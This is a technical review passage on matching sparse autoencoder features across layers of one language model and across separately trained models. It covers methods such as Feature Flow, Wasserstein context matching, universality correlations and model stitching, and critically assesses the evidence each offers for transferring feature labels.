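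Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity. Their SAEs for layers 0 to 4 have between 59 and 141 active latents per token, and choosing SAEs with more similar counts improved the results. But the SAEs for layers 5 to 9 have between 68 and 73, which is as even as in most later layers, and the labels still disagreed there. The paper also suggests that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Matched latents in early layers did activate together to some extent, so part of the failure may come from poor labels rather than poor matches.

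A further test skips a layer of the model by taking the activations from the SAE at layer t, reordering them with the permutation, and decoding them with the SAE for layer t + 1. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly, but decoding with layer t's own SAE, without any matching, worked at least as well. Neighbouring residual vectors are so similar that the test is weak evidence of whether individual matches are right.

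### Feature Flow

One-to-one matching assumes that every latent has a counterpart, which cannot be true if layers create new features. Feature Flow, a method by Laptev and colleagues, drops this assumption. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, it finds the highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in each of three other SAEs: those for the residual stream before the layer (s_R), the layer's MLP output (s_M) and its attention output (s_A).

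| s_R | s_M or s_A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | the feature persisted from the previous layer |
| high | at least one high | the MLP or attention processed an existing feature |
| low | at least one high | the MLP or attention created the feature |
| low | both low | decoder cosine does not explain the feature |

The thresholds for "high" and "low" vary by layer. Repeating the search layer by layer produces a flow graph, which traces a latent back towards the start of the model. The same search can run forward to find where a feature disappears. In one set of experiments, the team stopped extending the graph in each direction once s_R fell below 0.5.

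A low cosine does not prove that the model created or dropped a feature. In the GPT-2 experiment with 96 seeds, about a quarter of latents had no counterpart in an SAE retrained at the same layer. SAE training therefore likely accounts for some of the features that seem to appear or disappear in a flow graph.

Laptev and colleagues also checked whether a latent's three nearest matches were active when the latent was. On tokens from four text collections, the most common result for Gemma 2 2B was that none of the three were active. They suggest that some of these latents activate sporadically or have the wrong match. After layer 18, more latents had an active match only in the previous residual stream and fewer had one only in the MLP, which suggests that late layers create fewer features.

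In a causal test at layers 6, 12 and 18, the team removed a latent's match from the activation vector and checked whether the latent became inactive. Removing the nearest match deactivated the latent more often than removing a random one of the five nearest, but deactivating it completely usually required removing all its active matches. Part of this effect occurs because the residual stream carries the vector forward, so subtracting a direction before a layer also subtracts it from the copy passed to the next SAE.

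The team used steering to test whether the traced latents could control the model's output. To suppress a topic, they chose ten latents related to physics and used flow graphs to find related latents in other layers. Gemma 2 2B continued a sentence about the biggest problem in contemporary theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for coherence and for how much it discussed scientific concepts. Reducing the traced latents across several layers gave better combined scores than reducing only the original ten, and the results depended less on the strength of the intervention.

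To add a topic, the team started from single latents at layer 12 for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and used the prompt "I think". Activating the traced latents in all layers up to a chosen one usually strengthened the topic but sometimes made the text less coherent. In a smaller test on research methods, steering worked best at layer 5, which had none of the original latents, though the team did not carefully tune the settings in that test.

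These results show that flow graphs can find useful latents for steering. They are weaker evidence that the labels persist, because the team read the labels along each graph and selected starting latents whose meaning stayed relevant. The multi-layer interventions also changed more latents than the baseline, which could explain part of their advantage.

### Comparing contexts in a common layer

SAE Match and Feature Flow both compare decoder directions from different layers. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that this becomes inaccurate when the layers' activation vectors are distributed differently. They compare the contexts in which latents are active, in four steps:

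1. Run the same text through the model and, for each latent, keep the 500 tokens with the highest activations. Give each token a weight equal to its share of the latent's total activation on those tokens.
2. For every kept token, take the model's activation vector at one common layer. For matching, this is the later of the two layers.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two latents' weighted sets of vectors.
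4. Match each latent in the later layer to the closest latent in the earlier one.

The second step needs no learned map between layers, because every token has a vector at both. Suppose the first latent's tokens have vectors z_p and weights a_p, and the second latent's have vectors z_q and weights b_q. The Wasserstein distance is

W = min Σ π_pq ‖z_p − z_q‖

where π_pq ≥ 0 is the weight moved from token p to token q. The amounts leaving p add up to a_p, and the amounts reaching q add up to b_q. Energy-weighted transport, described earlier, moves mass between the latents of two dictionaries. Here the mass moves between the contexts of two latents.

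Unlike co-activation, this distance doesn't require the two latents to be active on the same tokens. If one is active on "Paris" in some passages and the other on "Paris" in different passages, the distance is small as long as the model represents these tokens similarly at the common layer. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant leaves the weights and the distance unchanged, so differences in scale between layers don't affect the result.

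A one-dimensional example shows how the Wasserstein distance differs from comparing averages. Suppose a latent's contexts lie at 0 and 2, with weight 0.5 each. One candidate has all its weight at 1, and the other has 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 2. The first candidate has the same average as the latent, but its distance is 1 because all the weight must move one unit. The second has a different average, but its distance is only 0.2 because a tenth of the weight must move two units. To save time, Cao and colleagues use averages to select the 25 closest candidates and compute the full distance only for those. In this example, a shortlist of one would exclude the better match.

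The paper also proves when a limited sample of text gives the right match. Let D(i, j) be the exact distance between latents i and j, and let D̂(i, j) be the estimate from the sample. The margin Δ_i is the gap between latent i's smallest and second-smallest exact distances. If every estimate for latent i is off by at most ε, then the estimated nearest latent is the true nearest one whenever

Δ_i > 2ε

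An error of at most ε can raise the best latent's distance by at most ε and lower a competitor's by at most ε. If the two smallest distances are 0.30 and 0.40, the match won't change as long as every error is below 0.05.

This guarantee covers only sampling error. The "true" match is the latent at the smallest exact distance, whether or not it has the same meaning. The user also has to estimate ε, and the shortlist could exclude the nearest latent before the method computes its distance. The margin is most useful for flagging matches whose two best candidates are almost tied, where a label from either candidate would need checking.

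### How the methods compare

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on the same 100 randomly sampled latents for each pair of layers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote a one-sentence label for each latent, based on the text that activated it most strongly. It also classified the two labels in each match as similar, possibly similar or different. They repeated the evaluation five times. Accuracy is the percentage of matches classified as similar.

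| Model and SAE location | Layers | Contexts (Cao and colleagues) | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Chained cosine | Chained SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 to 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – |
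| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 to 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

On neighbouring residual-stream layers in GPT-2, comparing contexts has no clear advantage over decoder cosine, as their scores differ by only two latents out of 100. The reported intervals, about two percentage points either way, cover only variation between the judge's five runs, and the choice of latents adds more uncertainty. When the team reran its own method with the same settings for another experiment, the method scored 72.2 per cent instead of 68.2.

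The large gap on Gemma is much harder to dismiss as noise, but its cause is unclear because the model, the SAE type and the location all differ from the GPT-2 test. Cao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, but for Gemma they used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which were trained on MLP outputs. The location is a plausible cause, since the argument for comparing directions across layers barely applies to MLP outputs. The earlier tests of SAE Match and Feature Flow on Gemma used residual-stream latents, so the low Gemma scores here do not contradict them.

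The SAE Match scores also come from a reimplementation that differs from the original. It uses only the decoder vectors, and it multiplies each by the latent's smallest positive activation in a text sample instead of its learned threshold. It also appears to choose the nearest latent for each target instead of finding a permutation. If so, the squared thresholds no longer cancel, and the method favours latents with low thresholds. For a target with a threshold of 1, a candidate with a cosine of 0.3 and a threshold of 1 has a squared distance of 1.4. An unrelated candidate, with a cosine of 0 and a threshold of 0.1, has a squared distance of 1.01 and would be chosen instead.

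Chaining performed poorly across many layers. From layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, chained cosine matching scored 7.8 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for direct matching. Six independent links scoring 66.2 per cent each would give about 8 per cent, so accumulated errors could explain the drop. On Gemma, the chained and direct scores from layer 12 to layer 25 are all too low to rank reliably, because some unrelated latents will have labels that are rated similar, and the comparison has no random pairs to measure how often this happens.

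Most of the gain on Gemma seems to come from comparing contexts in a common layer, and little from the Wasserstein distance. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues replaced each latent's set of vectors with its weighted average. Accuracy fell only from 58.6 to 55.2 per cent when matching Gemma's layer 12 to layer 13, and rose from 33.6 to 39.6 per cent when matching layer 12 to layer 25. Averaging takes less compute and may be good enough for matching labels.

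The judge's only evidence was generated labels, which biases the comparison towards the context method. The labels describe the text that activates each latent most strongly, and the context method matches latents on the same kind of text, while the decoder methods use no text. This bias is partly acceptable for label transfer, because most labels can be transferred if the matched latents activate on similar text. But both the labels and the context method can miss weaker activations.

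Cao and colleagues also ran a test that did not use labels. They replaced latents in the later layer with their matches and measured the model's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting the next token. The methods produced almost the same results. For Gemma layers 12 to 13, the cross-entropy was 2.74784 with context matching and 2.74774 with decoder cosine, although the accuracies were 58.6 and 20.4 per cent. For GPT-2 layers 5 to 6, the values were 3.775 and 3.774. The test therefore does not independently support the large difference in accuracy, possibly because replacing latents at one location affects the output too little to reveal bad matches.

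Human judgements supported the context method more strongly, though only within one layer. The team used latents from the layer 19 MLP of Gemma 2 2B that activate on the equals sign in sums such as "5+3=". Each latent's activation pattern over all 100 single-digit sums shows what it responds to, for example a first number of 5. Ten volunteers compared the methods' matches without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated the context method's matches substantially higher. The test shows that comparing contexts can reveal fine differences in meaning that comparing directions misses, but not that this advantage carries over to distant layers.

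### What a persisting direction means for a label

Latents at different layers can have the same direction but be active on completely different tokens. Suppose direction d represents pianos throughout a model. At layer 3, a latent with this direction is active on the 10 occurrences of "piano" in a text. By layer 12, attention has brought in information from earlier words, so a latent with the same direction is active on those 10 tokens and on 30 others, such as "keys". At layer 24, a third latent with direction d helps to predict the next word. It is active on 10 tokens, such as the last word of "she sat down at the", and never on "piano".

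All three latents have a decoder cosine of 1 with each other, but accurate labels would be "the word piano" at layer 3, "text about pianos" at layer 12 and "the next word is likely to be piano" at layer 24. If all activations have the same strength, the co-activation is 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.5 between layers 3 and 12, and 0 between layers 3 and 24. The label from layer 3 describes only 10 of the 40 activations at layer 12 and none of those at layer 24. Feature Flow would still classify the feature as persisting, which would be correct as a description of what the latents add to the vector.

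Real flow graphs also contain shifts in meaning. Laptev and colleagues traced a particle physics latent back from layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 8 onwards, every residual-stream label on the path concerns particle physics or a closely related topic. The label concerns mathematical notation or scientific data at layer 5, numerical survey data at layer 2, and neglect or care in family relationships at layer 0. The link between layers 6 and 7 has a cosine of only 0.30, compared with 0.82 for the best match in the layer 7 MLP. The early labels may therefore belong to different features that were joined to the path because the nearest-neighbour rule always returns a match, however weak.

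Labels from earlier layers can sometimes point to effects that a latent's own label leaves out. One latent at layer 12 is labelled as mentions of London, but other researchers had found that activating it strongly produced text about fashion, design and exhibitions. Its flow graph leads back to latents labelled as fashion, and Laptev and colleagues suggest that the London latent retains some of that meaning. This is an explanation of a known result in one selected example, but it gives a reason to keep the earlier labels as notes on a latent's possible effects, even where they don't describe when it is active.

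Whether the next layer's SAE responds to a direction is another question again, and decoder cosine does not answer it. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measure this with the product of one layer's decoder direction and the next layer's encoder row:

M_ji = w_j(next layer) · d_i(this layer)

A large positive value means latent i adds something that tends to activate latent j. The measure leaves out the encoder bias and the competition between latents for the K active places, so it describes a possible influence. The team also trained the latents at each layer to predict those at the next, which made these links more concentrated than in ordinary SAEs. They caution that structural links alone do not make latents interpretable.

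For labels that describe inputs, it is worth testing a latent's label on any latent in a neighbouring residual-stream layer with which it has a high decoder cosine. A low cosine is not a good reason to discard the label, particularly for MLP outputs, where context matching found many similar labels that decoder cosine missed.

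## Comparing separately trained models on the same text

Separately trained models do not share a residual stream, as neighbouring layers of one model do. Each model has its own coordinates, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is meaningless even if the vectors have the same number of dimensions, and it is undefined if the dimensions differ. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and look for latents that are active in the same places.

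### Why equal length is not enough

Suppose we rotate a model's residual stream with an orthogonal matrix R. Every part that writes a vector v to the stream now writes Rv, and every part that reads from the stream undoes the rotation first. With matching changes to the normalisation layers, the rotated model gives the same output on every text. An SAE latent with encoder row w and direction d becomes one with encoder row Rw and direction Rd. Its activations stay the same, because

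(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

but the cosine between d and Rd can take almost any value. Nothing in training makes two models settle on the same rotation.

A nearest-neighbour search would still return a partner for every latent. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, and the closest of 24,576 random candidates to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15. Models with a common origin are an exception. A chat model starts from its base model's weights and inherits its coordinates, so the two models' decoder directions may remain comparable.

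### Lining up the tokens

Activation correlation is unaffected by rotation, but it requires the two models' tokens to line up. They line up automatically if both models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but models from different companies often use different ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), align the tokens by extending a window of tokens for each model until both windows decode to the same string.

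Take the sentence "Prices doubled in 1989." and two invented tokenizers (ignoring spaces):

| Shared string | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Prices | Prices |
| doubled | doubled | dou + bled |
| in | in | in |
| 1989 | 198 + 9 | 19 + 89 |
| . | . | . |

For the year, the windows start as "198" and "19". The second is shorter, so it takes in the next token and becomes "1989". Now the first is shorter, so it also grows to "1989". The strings match, so both windows close and new ones start at the full stop. Six tokens in one model and seven in the other become five shared positions.

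The comparison then needs one activation per latent for each window. The last token is a sensible choice because it is the only point in the window where both models have processed exactly the same text, but this misses a latent that is active on "198" and inactive on the final "9". Taking the highest activation in the window would include that latent but would favour long windows. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that they could align 99.2 per cent of sequences, so differences in tokenization need not exclude much text.

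If a latent depends on a token that only one model has, aligning the tokens cannot give it a counterpart in the other model. For example, the second model might have a latent for the word ending "bled", which the first model never sees as a separate token here. The two studies below compare models with the same tokenizer, so latents may match less often between models from different families than these studies report.

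### Three claims about universality

Universality is the claim that separately trained models learn the same or corresponding features. Researchers use the word for at least three claims, which need different evidence:

- Individual features recur. Both models have a latent for "Monday" that is active on the same tokens.
- Corresponding features have similar geometry. If "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "March" in one model, the same is true in the other.
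- Circuits recur. Both models combine their features in similar steps to perform a task.

None of these claims implies the others. Two models could both have a latent for each month, but only one might arrange the months in a circle. They could also follow the same steps for a task but divide the intermediate results into different features. Reusing a label on inputs depends mainly on the first claim, while similar geometry matters more for building a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

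### Individual latents in Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested the first and third claims on two small models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and no attention; each layer instead keeps a running state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have vectors of 768 entries.

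The team trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran both models on a million tokens of SlimPajama, a public text collection. For each of the 294,912 Pythia latents, they computed the Pearson correlation with all 589,824 Mamba latents and kept the highest value, called the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. This value averaged 0.681, and it was above 0.7 for more than 55 per cent of Pythia latents and above 0.95 for more than 25 per cent. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291, with fewer than 15 per cent above 0.4.

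To separate the effect of architecture from other differences, Wang and colleagues repeated the search on a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and on new SAEs for the original Pythia. They also varied the settings:

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Same Pythia, new SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| SAEs with twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
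| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Activations on computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

A perfect match would score 1. In the main experiment, retraining the SAEs on the same language model lowers the score by 0.194, changing the language model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. Retraining the SAEs accounts for about 60 per cent of the total drop, and changing the architecture for only about 14 per cent. The true effect of the architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and having twice as many candidates for the best match can raise the score.

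The gap between Mamba and the second Pythia is about 0.03 to 0.06 in every row, so the result is hard to attribute to one choice of settings. Results for a third architecture, RWKV-169M, depended on the direction of matching. Pythia latents had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV latents, but only 0.49 when RWKV latents were matched to Pythia's. Mamba latents averaged 0.71 with RWKV's, against 0.55 in the other direction. Many RWKV latents therefore seem to lack a close counterpart in either of the other models. Without a seed comparison for RWKV, it is unclear whether this comes from the model or from its SAEs.

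Matched latents also tend to appear at the same relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and the best match for a latent at layer l of Pythia is most often near layer 2l of Mamba. The search does not favour similar depths, so this pattern is evidence that the matches are not accidental.

### What high and low correlations look like

The closest matches are mostly simple latents, such as those for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. In a pair with a correlation of 0.830, both labels describe the phrase "more or less". In a pair with a correlation of 0.355, the Pythia label describes kinds of intellectual works or parts of them, and the Mamba label describes long words related to books, videos and events. These two latents share a theme but activate most strongly on different examples of it.

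Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each latent's complexity from its ten strongest activating examples. More complex Pythia latents tended to have lower best correlations with latents in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A strict correlation threshold would therefore keep many labels about words and discard many about topics, including some that still roughly apply.

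To remove the effect of complexity, the team subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was within 0.05 of zero for more than 60 per cent of latents, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90 per cent. They took this as evidence that most features survive the change of architecture. However, a latent that scores 0.3 in both comparisons also has a difference of zero. The subtraction shows that changing the architecture lowers correlations little more than changing the seed does, but transferring a label still requires the correlation itself to be high.

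### A circuit in both architectures

The circuit comparison concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated pair of tokens. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, a later "Harry" should make "Potter" a likely next token. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", another head attends to that position and makes "Potter" more likely.

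Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the corresponding steps in Mamba. They ran the model on a text with a repeated pair and on a corrupted version in which the pair had a different second token. They replaced selected internal values from the first run with values from the second, and measured how much the correct prediction weakened. Replacing the state in layer 17 had the largest effect. Replacing it in layer 20 had a smaller effect, and replacing it in most other layers had almost none.

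In layer 17, the important information enters the state one token after "Potter". At that position, a local convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Harry" with "Potter". Both architectures store the second token together with the first and retrieve it when the first appears again, though Mamba stores it one position later. The team calls this similarity qualitative and did not measure it. The patches also changed Mamba's internal states, not matched SAE latents, so they do not test whether latents with similar activations have the same function in both models.

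### The geometry of matched latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues address the second claim, about geometry, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024, revised 2025). They pair latents by activation correlation, then compare the pairs' decoder directions using two measures that do not change when either space is rotated.

Put the decoder directions of n paired latents into two matrices, so that row i of each matrix belongs to pair i. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two rows within each matrix:

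D_A(i, j) = ‖a_i − a_j‖,  D_B(i, j) = ‖b_i − b_j‖

The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of the columns of A and a weighted sum of the columns of B that correlate as strongly as possible across the n pairs. It repeats this to find further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is less sensitive than RSA to some differences between the models' spaces. For example, stretching one space changes its distances, but a weighted sum can undo the stretching.

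Lan and colleagues filter the pairs before computing the scores, usually keeping between 10 and 30 per cent. They drop latents whose five strongest tokens include punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose latents share none of their five strongest tokens. They also drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and, for the main results, pairs in which several latents share a partner.

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | RSA |
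|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | – |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

As a null test, the team shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores. For the first row, shuffled pairs scored 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA. Nearly all layer pairs in the Pythia and Gemma comparisons, except those involving layer 0, scored higher than when shuffled. Middle layers scored highest. The similarity is therefore real for the pairs that remain, but the low RSA scores show that distances between latents agree only weakly.

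The team also tested groups of latents related to one topic. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 228 pairs related to time scored 0.59 on SVCCA, and 24 pairs related to emotions scored 0.83. With the pairs shuffled, the scores were 0.05 and 0.15. The 0.59 and 0.83 are not directly comparable, because a linear fit has fewer points to explain in a small group, which raises the score by chance. The team also chose group members by keyword rather than meaning, and one of the two most common keywords in the emotions group was "free", which often has nothing to do with emotion. In Gemma, 21 pairs related to countries failed the shuffle test (0.39 against 0.17, p = 0.07).

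### Why one score rose from 0.03 to 0.35

Lan and colleagues compared layer 2 of Pythia-70M with layer 3 of Pythia-160M. The SVCCA score was only 0.03 when they let several latents share a partner, but it rose to 0.35 for the same models and SAEs when they restricted the pairs to one-to-one. The restriction cut the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152, out of 32,768 latents in each SAE.

Shared partners lower the score because they pair identical rows in one matrix with different rows in the other. In one dimension, SVCCA is an ordinary correlation. Suppose five latents in A have coordinates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their partners in B have the same coordinates. The correlation is 1. Suppose A then gains five more latents, also at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, whose best partner is always the B latent at 5. The correlation falls to 0.5 because the new latents vary in A but not in B, even though the original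 five pairs still match exactly.

Lan and colleagues give a similar explanation, which is that shared partners collapse a region of one space into a point in the other. A jump this large is unusual, since the restriction changed the score only slightly for most layer pairs and lowered it for a few. But it shows that an SVCCA score describes the particular set of pairs measured, not the two models themselves. The low score did not show that the models were different, and the higher score covers less than 10 per cent of the latents.

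Some of the discarded pairs may also be valid matches, produced by splitting, that could still be useful for label transfer.

### Other explanations for the matches

The maximum of many correlations is high even when nothing matches, especially for rare latents in short texts. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 is active three times in the 30,000 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for Pythia. If the other SAE's 32,768 latents were each active on three random tokens, about ten of them would share a token with it, giving a correlation of about 0.33. This is well above the cutoff of 0.1, and the shared token could also satisfy the keyword filter. In the million tokens that Wang and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a highest correlation by chance of only about 0.02, even with 589,824 candidates.

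Wang's team also measured a chance level by replacing the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity. The averages from 16 repetitions implied that a random average had less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 0.196. That threshold is higher than the simple calculation suggests, presumably because random directions still pick up some structure in Mamba's activations, but it is far below 0.681. Lan's team argues instead that accidental pairs should add noise to the geometry and lower SVCCA, so they cannot easily explain a score of 0.70. The team also got similar results for Pythia using 90,000 tokens.

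Single-token latents are harder to rule out as an explanation. Both models receive the same tokens, so they could both have a latent for "Monday" without having learned anything similar about weekdays. Such latents have the highest correlations and are common in early layers. Complex latents correlate less with Mamba, but they also correlate less between two Pythias, so the result is not confined to trivial features. Because complex latents correlate less, the average of 0.681 overstates how well a label about an abstract topic would transfer.

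The conclusion is also limited because Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile. Comparing them is a good test of whether architecture affects which features a model learns, but it doesn't test whether models trained on different text learn the same features. Lan and colleagues likewise describe their models as similar. Their high scores come from models within one family, and the lowest score in the table above, for two Llama versions, covers only 7 per cent of one SAE's latents.

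Discarding unmatched latents makes the remaining geometry look more universal than the whole dictionary is. Lan and colleagues accept this and claim only that some subspaces are similar. They argue for weak universality, in which models share general principles but implement them differently, rather than strong universality, in which models learn the same features and circuits. They add that an unmatched latent may reflect a poor SAE. Only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs survived the filters when they used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly point out that when a latent appears in only one of two models, the other model may still have learned the concept without having a matching direction for it.

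### Controls with random weights and new seeds

In their GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that SAE latents can get good labels even when the language model has random weights. Lan and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, whose latents tended to respond to simple things such as single tokens. The sparsity of the text itself may be enough to produce such latents. If so, good labels on two SAEs are poor evidence that their models learned similar features.

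Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer. Both similarity scores were very low, and only about 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the similarities between trained models depend on training. However, the contrast is weaker than it seems, because only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs passed with these SAEs even when both models were trained.

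The control also omits a comparison between two models with different random weights. Both could have latents for the same tokens, and these latents would correlate highly even though neither model had learned anything. The random baseline for Mamba does not cover this case either, because it randomises the SAE but not the language model. Running the whole matching procedure on two random models would show how much agreement comes from the text and the tokenizer alone.

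Wang's team provides a seed baseline for each main setting, but the baselines in Lan's study vary too much to be of general use. Two seeds for Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers, while two seeds for a one-layer model trained on children's stories reached 0.94. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had little training, so 0.376 is a poor guide to the public SAEs in the main experiments. The score of 0.70 between two Gemma models therefore does not show that they are more alike than one Pythia model is to itself.

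The evidence is strongest for a limited form of the first claim. Many latents, especially simple ones, have close counterparts in a model with a different architecture, and SAE retraining accounts for more of the disagreement than architecture does. The evidence for similar geometry comes from a selected minority of latents, and that for similar circuits comes from one simple task.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

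In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, they converge towards a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If this were true in detail, we would expect close matches between language models too.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the k nearest images according to a vision model and the k nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many items the two lists shared:

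s_i = (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items. With k set to 10, they found that stronger language models agreed better with vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 items are too few to test detailed agreement. A small collection may contain only one other car, which will then be a car's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. When the team increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

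Part of such a fall is expected, because ten neighbours out of millions is a much finer test than ten out of a thousand. Scores stayed stable when k was always one hundredth of the collection's size. They also stayed stable with a small fixed k when both models were trained on the same kind of data. Images and text therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The trend towards better agreement in stronger language models also levelled off for recent ones.

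Another re-examination, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrects similarity scores for the agreement expected by chance. For video and language models, the correction sharply lowered scores comparing the overall shape of their spaces, but agreement between nearest neighbours remained significant and grew with the video model's capability. The paper takes this as support for convergence in local structure. In response to work of this kind, Koepke and colleagues argue that when models are compared on about a thousand items, even the ten nearest neighbours reflect only coarse categories.

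*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) criticises reporting only the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, because this hides where in the models the agreement arises. The Pythia and Mamba study also takes a maximum over layers, but it reports which layers the matched features come from.

None of this directly contradicts the SAE results. The scores compare whole activation vectors, not latents, and the sharp decline appears between images and text, not between models of the same kind. But coarse agreement is also a problem for labels. Two latents that are both active on texts about cars will correlate well in a small, varied sample that mentions few cars. Only a sample with many different texts about cars would show that one latent responds to racing and the other to repairs, so testing a narrow label requires many closely related texts.

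## Dictionaries and maps that link models by design

Matching compares dictionaries that are already trained, so it can find only the correspondences that separate training happened to produce. Researchers can also build the correspondence in, either by learning a map that transfers one model's SAE to another or by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has a counterpart in another model by construction, but it remains an open question whether the two behave alike and how much the link reduces reconstruction quality.

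### Stitching one model's SAE onto another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the residual streams of a smaller model A and a larger model B:

x_A ≈ D x_B + c,  x_B ≈ U x_A + e

They train both maps on the two models' activations for the same tokens. The loss adds the squared errors of the two maps to the errors of the round trips from A to B to A and from B to A to B, so each map nearly undoes the other.

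An SAE for A can then work on B in three steps: map B's vector down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, the three steps collapse into one SAE with new weights:

W_enc′ = W_enc D,  b_enc′ = W_enc c + b_enc

W_dec′ = U W_dec,  b_dec′ = U b_dec + e

Latent i keeps its number, and its decoder direction changes from d_i to U d_i. Any label for latent 512 of A's SAE becomes a candidate label for latent 512 of the new SAE.

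The new SAE can't use all of the larger model's space. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 entries and Pythia-160M's have 768, so D ignores at least 256 dimensions, and W_enc′ and W_dec′ have rank at most 512 however many latents the SAE has. Two vectors that differ only in the ignored dimensions produce the same latent activations, so a feature stored entirely in those dimensions gets no latent and therefore no label.

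Chen and colleagues say the rank limit partly explains why transferred SAEs work much worse than the originals, but their measurements suggest it accounts for only a small part of the gap. The last column below shows the added loss when the larger model's vector is mapped into the smaller space and back without any SAE.

| Models | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | Added loss, transferred SAE | Added loss, round trip only |
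|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The round trip passes through the same bottleneck but does far less damage, so most of the loss seems to arise in the SAE itself. The maps can encode information about the larger model in directions that the smaller model rarely uses, and training an SAE on the smaller model does little to make it preserve those directions.

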